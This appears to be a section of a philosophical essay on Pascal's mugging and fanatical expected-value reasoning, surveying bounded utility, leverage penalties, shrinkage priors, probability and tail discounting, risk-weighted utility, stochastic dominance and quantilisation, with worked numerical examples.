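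A bounded utility function always has a finite expectation, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function avoids the problem if and only if it is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to whole policies and listed the assumptions an agent could give up. The agent could bound its utility function, which he thought might be the simplest choice, care about something other than its perceptions, consider fewer hypotheses or adopt an uncomputable utility function. His uncomputable example is an agent that values each sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but its expectation is finite because the agent's prior probability for a program falls faster with length than the utility rises. Nobody would want such values, but the example shows that the problem arises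 when utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink, so an agent can avoid it by making its utilities grow more slowly or its probabilities shrink faster.

### The case for a limit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims that the axioms behind expected utility, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, already require utilities to be bounded. Hájek and Jackson disagree in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. They say that the continuity axiom forbids any single outcome of infinite utility but allows finite utilities to increase without limit.

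Whether the axioms require bounded utility depends on which gambles they cover. An agent that counts every life equally can satisfy them for all gambles with finitely many outcomes. If the axioms must also cover the St Petersburg game, the agent needs a bound, because without one the game would have infinite utility, which continuity forbids. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes changing the axioms instead, so that such games are "second-class citizens" that the agent need not be able to rank. The axioms therefore give an agent a reason to bound its utility only if it already wants to rank every infinite game.

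*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post from October 2025, relies on a different argument, from the philosopher Vann McGee. An agent whose utility has no upper limit will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. In a simple version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and on toss n the agent wins 2ⁿ units of utility for tails and loses 2ⁿ − 1 for heads. Each toss has an expected gain of half a unit, so the agent accepts every bet. But it finishes one unit down whenever heads comes. If that is on the first toss, it loses 1; if on the second, it has won 2 and loses 3; if on the third, it has won 6 and loses 7. An agent with bounded utility eventually stops accepting, because nobody can offer it a large enough prize for tails.

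No one can make infinitely many bets, however, and an agent that stops after ten tosses has made an ordinary long-shot gamble. It loses one unit with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024 and otherwise wins 2,046. McGee replies that it would be surprising if an agent were rational only because it had finitely many choices to make. One commenter on the post compares the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to be plus infinity if you pair the terms one way and minus infinity if you pair them another, yet no one concludes that there is a largest whole number. The comparison weakens the argument a good deal, but an agent with unbounded utility still has no way to tell which infinite packages of good bets to refuse.

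The post's writer finds introspection more persuasive than the proof. When he imagines an ideal world and keeps improving it, each improvement seems to add less than the one before. Another commenter wants a reason for this that doesn't depend on the need to stop muggers. Cramer had such a reason for money, since a person can use only so much of it, but it is harder to say why saving a life should matter less when many other people are alive and well.

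### How large the limit should be

A limit on utility stops a mugger only if the limit multiplied by the probability that he is honest is less than the value of what he asks for. Suppose an agent values each life at one unit, up to 10¹² lives, and ignores any beyond that. If it thinks the mugger has a 10⁻⁹ probability of being honest, he can still offer it an expected 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 units, so it will hand over something worth one unit.

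This agent would also pay the mugger in the pub. At his odds of one in a quadrillion, a trillion lives are worth a thousandth of a life, or $5,000 at $5 million a life. If humanity is 99 per cent likely to die out early anyway, buying the pint is still worth $50. Under the same assumption, a limit of a billion lives reduces that to five cents, so Pascal would not spend his £2.

A low limit has its own problems, which are easiest to see with a smooth function. Let u(x) = x/(x + 1000), where x is the amount of some good. As x grows, u(x) approaches 1 but never reaches it. A gamble that yields a prize with probability p, and otherwise nothing, therefore has an expected utility below p, however large the prize.

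| Amount the agent has for certain | Utility | It refuses any prize whose probability is no higher than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 99,000 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 999,000 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

An agent sure of 99,000 refuses a 98.9 per cent chance of any larger amount, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.989 and the sure amount's utility is 0.99. Philosophers call this timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas prove a general result about how hard it is to avoid both timidity and recklessness. The same agent still takes long shots when it has little to lose, and would give up one unit for a one-in-a-thousand chance of anything over a million.

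Replacing 1,000 with a larger constant k delays the timidity but makes the agent easier to mug. Consider again the public authority that can remove a one-in-ten-million risk that 100 million people all die, at a cost equal to saving four lives. If it values x lives saved at x/(x + k), it should pay when

10⁻⁷ × 10⁸/(10⁸ + k) > 4/(4 + k)

which requires k to be at least about 67 million. Now suppose that a mugger asks the authority for $5, a millionth of a life. With k at 67 million, that is worth 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ units. The authority refuses the stranger whom it believes with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, however much he promises. But it pays one whom it believes with a probability of 10⁻¹³, if he promises enough. Any larger k lets in muggers who are less credible still.

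A defender can reasonably reply that the authority's loss is small. With k at 67 million, a mugger whose promise the authority gives a probability of 10⁻¹³ can never get more than about $33 from it, even if he promises 3^^^^3 lives or more. An unbounded maximiser has no such limit on its losses. This limit seems to be the best feature of bounded utility, but it doesn't protect an agent against someone who knows the agent's bound and finds a more credible story.

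Utility needs a lower limit too, or a mugger could switch from promises to threats. But an agent near its lower limit hardly cares how much worse things get. Suppose a coin will give someone one extra happy day on heads and a trillion days of torture on tails, and utility falls with days of torture just as it rises with happy days in the function above. The agent would accept an offer to double both amounts, because the second happy day adds almost a thousandth of a unit of utility, while the second trillion days of torture subtract less than a billionth.

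### Not knowing where the limit is

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asks how anyone would find their own limit on utility. A limit low enough to matter in practice seems to make the agent insensitive to how much good it could do, while one as large as the numbers in up-arrow notation might as well not exist. The writer replies that his limit is above his hopes for humanity, though not wildly above them, but nobody could program a limit described that way.

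An agent might treat its limit as one more thing it is uncertain about. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that lives stop counting at 10⁹ and 1 per cent confident that they stop at 10²⁵. The stranger who offers to save 10³⁰ lives, and whom it believes with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, then has an expected value of

10⁻²⁰ × (0.99 × 10⁹ + 0.01 × 10²⁵) ≈ 1,000 lives

so the agent pays. Nearly all of that value comes from the limit it thinks is probably wrong. If it believes with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ that the limit is 2ⁿ lives, its expected limit is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the same sum as in the St Petersburg game.

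The agent can prevent this by scaling each candidate function to run from 0 to 1. The stranger's offer is then worth at most 10⁻²⁰, so the agent gives him nothing. But the lowest limit now has too much influence. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident in a limit of 10⁹ lives and 1 per cent confident in a limit of ten. Saving ten lives for certain scores just over 0.01, nearly all of it from the function with the limit of ten. A 90 per cent chance of saving a million lives scores 0.0099, so the agent saves the ten. The agent needs a principled way to compare one limit with another, and neither method of averaging provides one.

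An agent that knows the limit on its utility must also know how close the world already is to that limit, which is why the lives of the ancient Egyptians affected the trustees' decision.

### Penalising claims of vast influence

Someone who thinks that every life counts equally will want to correct the probabilities instead. The economist Robin Hanson suggested how in a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. If N people exist, only a few of them can each control the fate of all N, so an agent's prior probability of being one of those few should be roughly 1/N. A stranger who claims that the agent's five dollars will save N people is claiming that the agent is one of those few.

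Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty. It cancels the size of the claim exactly, because N lives multiplied by 1/N is one life, whatever N is, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his number. The penalty also avoids de Blanc's theorem, because the agent's probabilities fall as fast as the stakes rise, and so faster than any computable function. Bostrom's mugger offers extra days to Pascal himself, not to a crowd, but Yudkowsky says the reasoning applies to any event that would determine a vast number of other events.

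But one life for five dollars is still a bargain. Yudkowsky's imagined victim notices this and haggles, and ends up paying a penny for proportionally fewer lives. The expected value of all such offers together is also infinite, since the chance of saving N lives contributes one life, the chance of saving N + 1 contributes another, and so on. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. At $5 million a life, the complexity penalty has to reduce the offer's expected value by a further factor of a million before five dollars is too much, and twenty extra bits of complexity are just enough to do that.

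Yudkowsky's main worry is that no evidence available to a human could overcome a prior as low as one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). He imagines a mugger who promises to save a googolplex of people. A victim with that prior refuses, and still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky above the alley and shows himself at a control panel while people in the next street scream. To overcome the prior, the victim would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. Human senses could not provide such evidence, because it would always be more probable that the victim's neurons had misfired.

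A few days later a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could run a googolplex of minds, so people alive today could affect that many minds. He tells her the equations are too improbable to believe. This result seems worse than the scene in the alley, because the hypothesis came from a physicist and involves no magic.

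The penalty blocks belief only at such sizes. Yudkowsky estimates that our descendants could live around 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ people have lived so far. The chance that an arbitrary person is among the few on whom that future depends is then around 10⁻⁶⁸. It takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome a probability this small, and human eyes take in about a million bits a second, so an agent can learn that it lives on the early Earth by looking around the room.

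Yudkowsky also found that the victim needn't ignore the hole in the sky. If such a sight is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability of saving N people rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and paying is worth a billion expected lives. The victim's willingness to pay depends only on the strength of the evidence, so the rule is hard to exploit by naming larger numbers. It is also hard to exploit with simple tricks, since a display that any conjuror can stage isn't much more likely if the story is true. But the rule leads to very odd behaviour after strong evidence. Even with the factor of a million taken off for complexity, the victim should hand over up to $5 billion to someone he thinks is almost certainly a fraud.

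If the sky opened, Yudkowsky himself would instead conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a low probability, and he would ask the mugger to explain. He defends this departure from ordinary probability theory by arguing that a mind with limited computing power can't foresee everything its assumptions imply. His response is sensible, but it requires the agent to set aside its formula and use judgement at the crucial moment. He admits that this part is underspecified, and he later changed his description of the whole problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

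### The best-looking option

Some corrections don't need a theory about one's place in the universe. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the agent's estimates are right on average.

Suppose that ten options are equally good, and that the estimate of each one's value is unbiased but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. An agent who chooses the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by about 1.54 units on average. With a hundred options, the average overestimate is about 2.5 units. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose values have been overestimated.

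The effect is larger when the estimates are rougher, and an agent may be wrong by several powers of ten. If the errors have a standard deviation of three powers of ten, the best-looking of ten equal options is typically overestimated by a factor of about 40,000. A naive maximiser who compares many speculative schemes and chooses the one with the highest estimate has probably chosen the one with the largest error. This is a good reason to distrust the pub mugger's figures, and it also applies to speculative estimates when there is no mugger.

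Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution for how good options of that kind tend to be. Let the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Let each estimate e equal the true value plus a normal error with standard deviation t. Then

corrected value = m + (e − m) × s²/(s² + t²)

The larger the error compared with the real spread of values, the further the estimate shrinks towards m. If the ten options are truly equal, s is zero and every estimate shrinks all the way to m, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that looked best.

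Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this to giving in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He considers a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that prior the formula gives these results:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
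| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

After the correction, a well-supported estimate of 2 ranks above a vague estimate of 1,000. If the error always grows in proportion to the claim, larger claims have smaller corrected values, so a mugger weakens his case by raising his number. The correction therefore does better than a fixed discount, which a mugger can always overcome by promising more.

### What the prior has to assume

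This success depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make extreme values almost impossible. On Karnofsky's prior, the probability that an action is worth more than 1,000 units is below 10 to the power of −217,000. The last row of the table shows the drawback: an agent with careful measurements of 1,000, accurate to within ten or so, concludes that the true value is about 10. The agent is dismissing its evidence, as Yudkowsky's victim did when he rejected his colleague's equations.

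A prior with heavier tails lets the agent respond to good evidence. Under a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, the chance of a value above 1,000 is about one in 3,000, and the same careful measurement yields a corrected value of 999.8. But the heavier tails also raise the corrected value of the vague estimate. For an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, the corrected value is about 0.95 instead of 0.001, and it stays near 0.95 however large the claim becomes. If the tails are any heavier, the corrected value grows without limit as the claim grows, so the mugger wins by naming a bigger number.

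Karnofsky also considers a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution. If the prior and the error have the same spread in powers of ten, an estimate of 10³⁰ shrinks to around 10¹⁵. A mugger can undo this correction by claiming 10⁶⁰, which shrinks to around 10³⁰. The result depends as much on the size of the error as on the shape of the prior. If the agent's uncertainty about the exponent grows as fast as the exponent, the larger claim doesn't help the mugger.

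Chris Smith objected in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the correction requires the knowledge it was meant to supply. An agent turns to it because it doesn't know how far to trust a speculative estimate. To apply the formula, the agent needs to know how good such options usually are and how large such errors usually are, but an agent that knew these things wouldn't have had much of a problem. For an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, priors with standard deviations of 1, 100 and 1,000 give corrected values of 0.001, 9.9 and 500, so the agent's choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of up to 500,000.

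Smith's objection is weaker where there are records. Someone who has evaluated two hundred health programmes and later learned how they turned out can estimate both spreads from the results, and will choose better by shrinking their estimates. Karnofsky suggests that people can similarly draw their prior from life experience. But experience of ordinary decisions provides almost no evidence about the tails of the distribution, even though it establishes the middle. Even with ten thousand past choices to learn from, we couldn't tell whether a prior should give vast payoffs a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the decision about the mugger depends on that difference.

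### Ruling hypotheses out

Another proposal accepts that evidence can't settle the probabilities of extreme outcomes and stipulates them instead. The agent starts with a prior in which larger effects of its actions are less probable in proportion to their size, and infinite effects have zero probability. Critics call this dogmatic, and some defenders have adopted the word. The prior still permits many long shots. For example, a voter in a close election among N people has roughly a 1/N chance of changing a result that matters to all N, and the agent can accept that estimate because there is a definite reason to believe it.

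The obvious objection is that the agent believes something because it dislikes the alternative, when beliefs should come from evidence and decisions from beliefs. Defenders answer that all learning depends on a similar assumption. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If the agent began by treating every possible sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, it must still assign a probability of one half to heads on the next toss. It can learn from the run only if it assumed at the start that simple patterns are more probable, and no experience could have justified that assumption without relying on it. Anyone who accepts Occam's razor because thinking would be impossible without it can't easily object to accepting a prior because it makes choosing possible.

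The comparison supports a low starting probability better than it supports zero. Occam's razor makes complicated hypotheses improbable, but enough evidence can still establish them, whereas no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Someone who woke up in heaven and spent a million years there would still have to be certain that it would end. Hájek and Jackson discuss a principle called regularity, which would allow a probability of zero only for impossibilities. They note that ordinary physics poses a problem for this principle, because a radium atom could decay at exactly noon even though the chance of that is zero. But they add that a probability of zero may be dogmatic if the evidence doesn't warrant it.

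An agent could instead rule out only finite effects above some size. But if it assigns zero probability to saving more than 10¹² lives, a mugger can promise to save exactly 10¹². If the agent gives that promise a probability of 10⁻⁹, its expected value is 1,000 units, the same as before.

The prior also has to fit what the agent values. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an agent that gains one unit of utility for each planet in the universe and assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to there being n planets. Its utility is unbounded, but its expected utility is 2. If n planets were worth 2ⁿ units instead, the same probabilities would give the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as Menger's prizes did. To keep its expected utility finite, an agent that came to value planets this way would have to change its beliefs about how many there are.

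Some defenders of the dogmatic prior avoid the charge of wishful thinking by denying that its probabilities describe beliefs. On their view, a probability of zero means only that the agent won't let a possibility affect its choices, whether or not it believes the possibility is real. But the agent has then adopted a new rule, which tells it to ignore certain possibilities when it chooses, instead of correcting the old rule's inputs. It needs some way to decide which possibilities to ignore.

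## Changing the rule: ignoring small probabilities, weighting risk and limiting the search

The simplest way to decide which possibilities to ignore is by their probability. The agent picks a threshold, treats every probability below it as zero and maximises expected utility over the rest. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for his own St Petersburg game, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this approach probability discounting and compares versions of it.

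Kosonen shows why someone might want to ignore small probabilities with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss that will decide humanity's fate. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will make the offer again. The coin is so biased that heads will almost certainly never come up in a billion years of tosses, but Satan promises enough planets to give each toss a high expected value, so Pascal accepts every time. Monton's objection about the long run applies here, since even a billion years is too short for heads to be likely. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he warns that maximisers can end up "(with high probability) poor and on death's door".

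The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues instead from the fact that decision theory already requires agents to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Because choosing is a practical activity, he argues, agents can't be required to judge with infinite precision what counts as zero. He concludes that they may ignore very small probabilities, while Monton thinks they must. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses ignoring small probabilities as one of the decision theories in a tool that helps donors build a portfolio of gifts.

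### Where to put the threshold

In the eighteenth century, Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on risks of death that don't worry anyone. Monton starts from coin tosses and says that each person may choose a threshold, within reason. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes that an agent ignore a probability if it should expect fewer than one payoff from all the deals of that kind it could make in its life. For an agent that could make one deal a second for sixty years, the threshold is about 1 in 1.9 billion.

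| Threshold | Basis | Pub mugger's pint (10⁻¹⁵) | Shared risk to 100 million people (10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Fifty tails in a row | Count | Count |
| Lifetime rule: about 1 in 1.9 billion | One deal a second for sixty years | Ignore | Count |

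All four thresholds tell Pascal to ignore Bostrom's mugger, whose promise he gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, however much the mugger promises. The lifetime rule also gives the most sensible answers in the last two columns, but only because it assumes a deal every second. A commenter on the post objects that the rule would have people leave their seat belts off, since few of them will be in even one serious car crash. Lowering the cutoff from one expected occurrence to a hundredth of one would fix that, but then the agent is choosing the number to get the answer it wants.

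The same commenter describes an "Inverse Lottery" for anyone who ignores such risks. Ten thousand people take a ticket. Each receives a dollar, except for one chosen at random who must pay $20,000. Someone who ignores the 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay sees the ticket as a free dollar, and the organiser makes a profit of $10,001.

An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold is still reckless about those just above it. Kosonen points out that if the threshold is slightly below 1 in 2 quadrillion, an agent with unbounded utility would give up any certain good, however great, for a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a large enough payoff. A vague threshold makes the change in behaviour less abrupt, but a mugger who knows roughly where it lies can work on making his promise more credible instead of larger.

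### Splitting outcomes and adding up risks

A threshold also requires the agent to decide what counts as one possibility. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number N. If N is 20,000, only one of the 20,002 outcomes is a loss, and the average gain is about $10,000. But each outcome has a probability of 1 in 20,002, so an agent with Buffon's threshold ignores them all and has nothing left to evaluate.

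An agent can make the probability of any outcome small enough to ignore by dividing the outcome into more specific ones. A 1 per cent risk of dying in the next year consists of 525,600 risks of dying in a particular minute, each of about one in 53 million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this problem partition sensitivity.

One remedy is to treat outcomes as the same if the agent doesn't care which of them happens. This combines the minutes of the year into one outcome, but it doesn't combine the prizes in Pruss's game, since each is worth a dollar more than the last. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group's probability is above the threshold. This works for Pruss's game, but it can make the agent vulnerable to the mugger again. The group containing his prize must include ordinary outcomes to be probable enough to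 count, and if the agent then averages over the group, his prize contributes as much as it did under the original rule.

Small risks can also add up to large ones. Suppose a delivery firm can save a cent on each journey by skipping a safety check, which adds a one-in-ten-million chance that someone will die. If a life is valued at $5 million, the added risk has an expected cost of 50 cents, so a plain maximiser does the check. A firm that ignores probabilities below one in a million skips it every time. Over 100 million journeys it saves $1 million and kills ten people on average, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000.

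Smith and Monton answer a related objection by saying that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. This solves the firm's problem, because the firm can apply its threshold to the whole year's journeys. With a threshold as low as Monton's, the problem would arise only with more than a quadrillion journeys.

Combining choices is harder when they belong to different people. In an example of Kosonen's, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. An operator can avoid this by considering what the whole group could achieve. But then whether she should fire depends on how many other systems there are, even if they are far away and she can't affect them. The trustees' choice depended on the ancient Egyptians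 in much the same way.

### Cutting off the tails

Simple discounting has another flaw, which Kosonen demonstrates with an artificially high threshold of 3 per cent. Gamble A pays $10 with a probability of 50 per cent, $100 with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise nothing. Gamble B is the same, except that in one of the cases where A pays $10, with a probability of 1 per cent, B pays $100. B can't turn out worse than A and may turn out better. But the agent ignores the $100 prizes in both gambles and rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, which gives

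A: 10 × 0.50/0.99 ≈ 5.05

B: 10 × 0.49/0.98 = 5.00

so it chooses A. Raising a prize from $10 to $100 made the gamble less attractive, because it moved that prize into the part the agent ignores.

Discounting improbable states of the world, instead of improbable outcomes, leads to circular preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and an agent ignores any state with a probability below 2 per cent. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, option B always pays $10, and option C pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1. The agent prefers A to B because A's 2 per cent chance of $1,000 meets the threshold. It prefers B to C because C's 1 per cent chance of $1,000 falls below it. But it prefers C to A, because the two options pay the same on 1 and different amounts on 2, so 1 and 2 count as separate states with a probability of 1 per cent each. The agent ignores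 both, and on every other number C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

Tail discounting avoids both results. The agent orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, removes probability t from each end and calculates the expected utility of the middle. If two gambles tie, it compares them without removing anything. With t at 3 per cent, A and B in the first example both come to about 5.1, and B wins the tie-break. In Pruss's game with Buffon's threshold, the agent removes about two results from each end and still values the game at about $10,000.

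A tail discounter usually refuses the mugger, whatever the mugger promises, because the prize lies in the top slice of outcomes, which the discounter ignores. But suppose Pascal discounts tails and thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of going to heaven, which would be better than the prize. The top slice then covers only a small part of his chance of heaven, the prize falls in the middle, where he counts it, and he pays the mugger. He can avoid this by trimming each option's gains and losses relative to doing nothing. Kosonen notes that he must then sometimes prefer a stochastically dominated option.

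A tail discounter can also overlook a disaster. Let t be 1 per cent, and compare a 98 per cent chance of $1 and otherwise nothing with a 99 per cent chance of $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. After trimming, the first gamble is worth about 99 cents and the second exactly $1, so the agent takes the second. It would do the same if the loss were $1 trillion. The second gamble differs from the first only in replacing the 2 per cent chance of nothing with a 2 per cent chance of facing an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. Yet the agent would turn down that even chance if it were offered alone. These preferences violate the independence axiom and expose the agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

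Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads back to reckless verdicts or makes preferences circular, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't avoid the dilemma.

### Weighting the chance of doing better

Instead of dropping the smallest probabilities, an agent can change how much every probability counts. This is the idea behind the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. If a gamble yields a good outcome y with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome x, its value is

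REU = u(x) + r(p) × (u(y) − u(x))

The agent is sure of getting at least u(x), and the function r determines how much weight to give a chance p of improving on that. r rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth 25. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts from the utility of the worst and adds each further improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

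The best argument for the theory is that it allows some preferences that seem reasonable but that expected utility rules out. The economist Maurice Allais noticed that many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility, but the theory allows both. If $1 million is worth one unit, $5 million is worth two and r(p) = p², the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901. In the second pair, the chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

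Suppose the stranger offers 10³⁰ lives for five dollars, and the agent believes him with probability 10⁻²⁰. With r(p) = p², his offer is worth 10⁻⁴⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ lives, and five dollars is worth 10⁻⁶ lives, so the agent keeps its money. If he offers 10³⁵ lives instead, it pays. A plain maximiser pays when the prize is more than 1/p times the price. This agent pays when the prize is more than 1/p² times the price, so the stranger can still get the money by offering more lives. Any other r has the same problem if it is above zero for every positive probability and utility is unbounded. If r is zero up to some probability, the theory becomes a version of discounting. Tail discounting without its tie-break is risk-weighted utility with an r that is flat at both ends.

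The agent is even easier to mug with a threat. Suppose that refusing leads to D deaths with probability p. The chance of avoiding them is 1 − p, so with r(p) = p² refusing is worth

−D + (1 − p)² × D ≈ −2pD

The agent's attitude to risk serves it well in the public authority's problem, where it values removing the shared risk at twenty lives instead of ten. But a mugger whose promises don't persuade the agent can threaten to kill the people he was offering to save. The agent will therefore pay up to twice as much as a plain maximiser to avoid the threat.

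### Rejecting only what is clearly worse

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance, the principle in Wilkinson's argument that compares gambles by how likely they are to reach each level of value. Under this rule, an agent must reject any option that another option dominates and may choose any of the rest.

This looks far too weak, because it doesn't decide between saving one life for certain and an even chance of saving three. The first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save three, so neither dominates. But Tarsney argues that agents should also consider their uncertainty about everything their choice doesn't affect. For example, a young investor who cares about her wealth at 65 must add the value of the fund she chooses now to the unknown value of everything else she will own by then. Someone who cares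 about the total value of the world has similar but much greater uncertainty.

Background uncertainty made Wilkinson's agent accept long shots, and a simple model shows where that effect stops. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, with a scale of s lives. Then a chance p of saving V lives dominates saving v lives for certain if

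p × (1 − e^(−V/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−v/s)

In the example above, the even chance of saving three lives ranks higher once s is more than about 2.1 lives. When V and v are both small compared with s, the condition is very nearly pV ≥ v, which is the test a plain maximiser uses. When V is much larger than s, the condition is very nearly p ≥ v/s, and the size of V no longer matters.

With s at ten billion lives, the authority has to pay to remove the shared risk. The agent has to pay the stranger who asks for five dollars only if it believes him with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶/10¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶. At 10⁻²⁰ it may either pay or refuse, even if he offers 3^^^^3 lives. Tarsney thinks this is the right verdict, because he wants to vindicate the intuition that such long shots are optional, not that they are irrational. He has in mind Bostrom's argument that future civilisation might support 10⁵² lives, so that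 the tiniest reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any good we can do now. In the Laplace model, a donor who could save one life for certain may decline a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing those future lives unless s is at least about 10³⁰ lives.

The rule gives the right answer in the original case, and still does when the mugger promises more. Its weakness is that whether a gamble is required or optional depends on how uncertain the agent is and how little the mugger asks for. The pub mugger's chance of one in a quadrillion is high enough to make buying the pint required. If s were 10¹⁵ lives, which isn't far-fetched for someone who wonders how many planets are inhabited, paying the stranger five dollars would be required too. The rule is also not quite a decision procedure. When no option dominates, it doesn't determine which to choose, so an agent that has to act needs another way to decide.

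### Stopping the search early

A maximiser also gets into trouble because it looks for the best option, and the option that looks best may be a mugger's. The economist Herbert Simon described an alternative called satisficing, in which the agent sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. If Pascal is content to walk home with his wallet, he has no reason to consider the mugger's offer, however large it is. But if he wants to save at least ten lives and his money will save only two, he keeps looking, and the mugger's offer is the first to meet his standard. A low standard protects him but makes him pass up good opportunities.

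Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise limit for AI systems, called quantilisation. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how often people in the same position would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. The agent imitates the base distribution if q is 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

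Suppose one person in a thousand would pay the mugger, and paying has the highest expected utility. A 1 per cent quantiliser chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of the base distribution. Paying makes up a tenth of that 1 per cent, so the quantiliser pays 10 per cent of the time. A larger promise from the mugger doesn't change this, because paying already ranks first.

The agent is never more than 1/q times as likely to take an action as the base distribution is. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

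expected cost to the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

This limit holds even if the designer never thought of the cost. In the mugging, the base distribution loses half a cent on average and the quantiliser loses 50 cents, the most the limit allows. The protection is better against terrible demands, because people rarely agree to them. If one person in a billion would bomb a building for the mugger, a 1 per cent quantiliser does so at most once in ten million times. The other rules in this section have no comparable safeguard, since they depend only on how good and how probable the outcomes are.

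Someone who knows the procedure can still exploit it. A mugger who repeats his offer twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of being paid at least once. He can also ask for something people often agree to. If one person in twenty would buy a stranger a pint and doing so ranks first, it fills the top 1 per cent and the quantiliser buys the pint every time. A two-step plan is more dangerous if the agent quantilises each step separately, because each step can become a hundred times as likely and the whole plan 10,000 times as likely. Quantilising over complete plans limits the factor to a hundred.

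The agent also gives up most good ideas that are unusual. If only one health official in a million would think of the best vaccination programme, a 1 per cent quantiliser adopts it at most one time in 10,000. A smaller q can raise that chance, but it makes the agent less safe by the same factor.

### Treating offers as attacks

Razdan's engineering preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* treats the mugging as a security problem, in which the attacker loses nothing by making a promise he never has to keep. Razdan therefore wants agents to ignore any outcome with a probability below a threshold ε, and to keep an estimate of how often people make malicious offers. He also recommends, but does not require, a limit on utility.

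His threshold is at least as high as the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, for example through faulty hardware or corrupted software. He suggests that this probability might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. He argues that if a hypothesis starts out less likely than such a failure, no evidence can make it more likely than the failure, because the failure would explain the same evidence.

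This seems to be a mistake. Any particular sequence of forty fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻¹². An agent that sees the tosses should still believe that the sequence it saw occurred, even though that sequence was initially less likely than a malfunction. A malfunction could have produced any sequence, so it doesn't explain this one particularly well. The argument works only for hypotheses whose evidence a malfunctioning agent would be likely to imagine.

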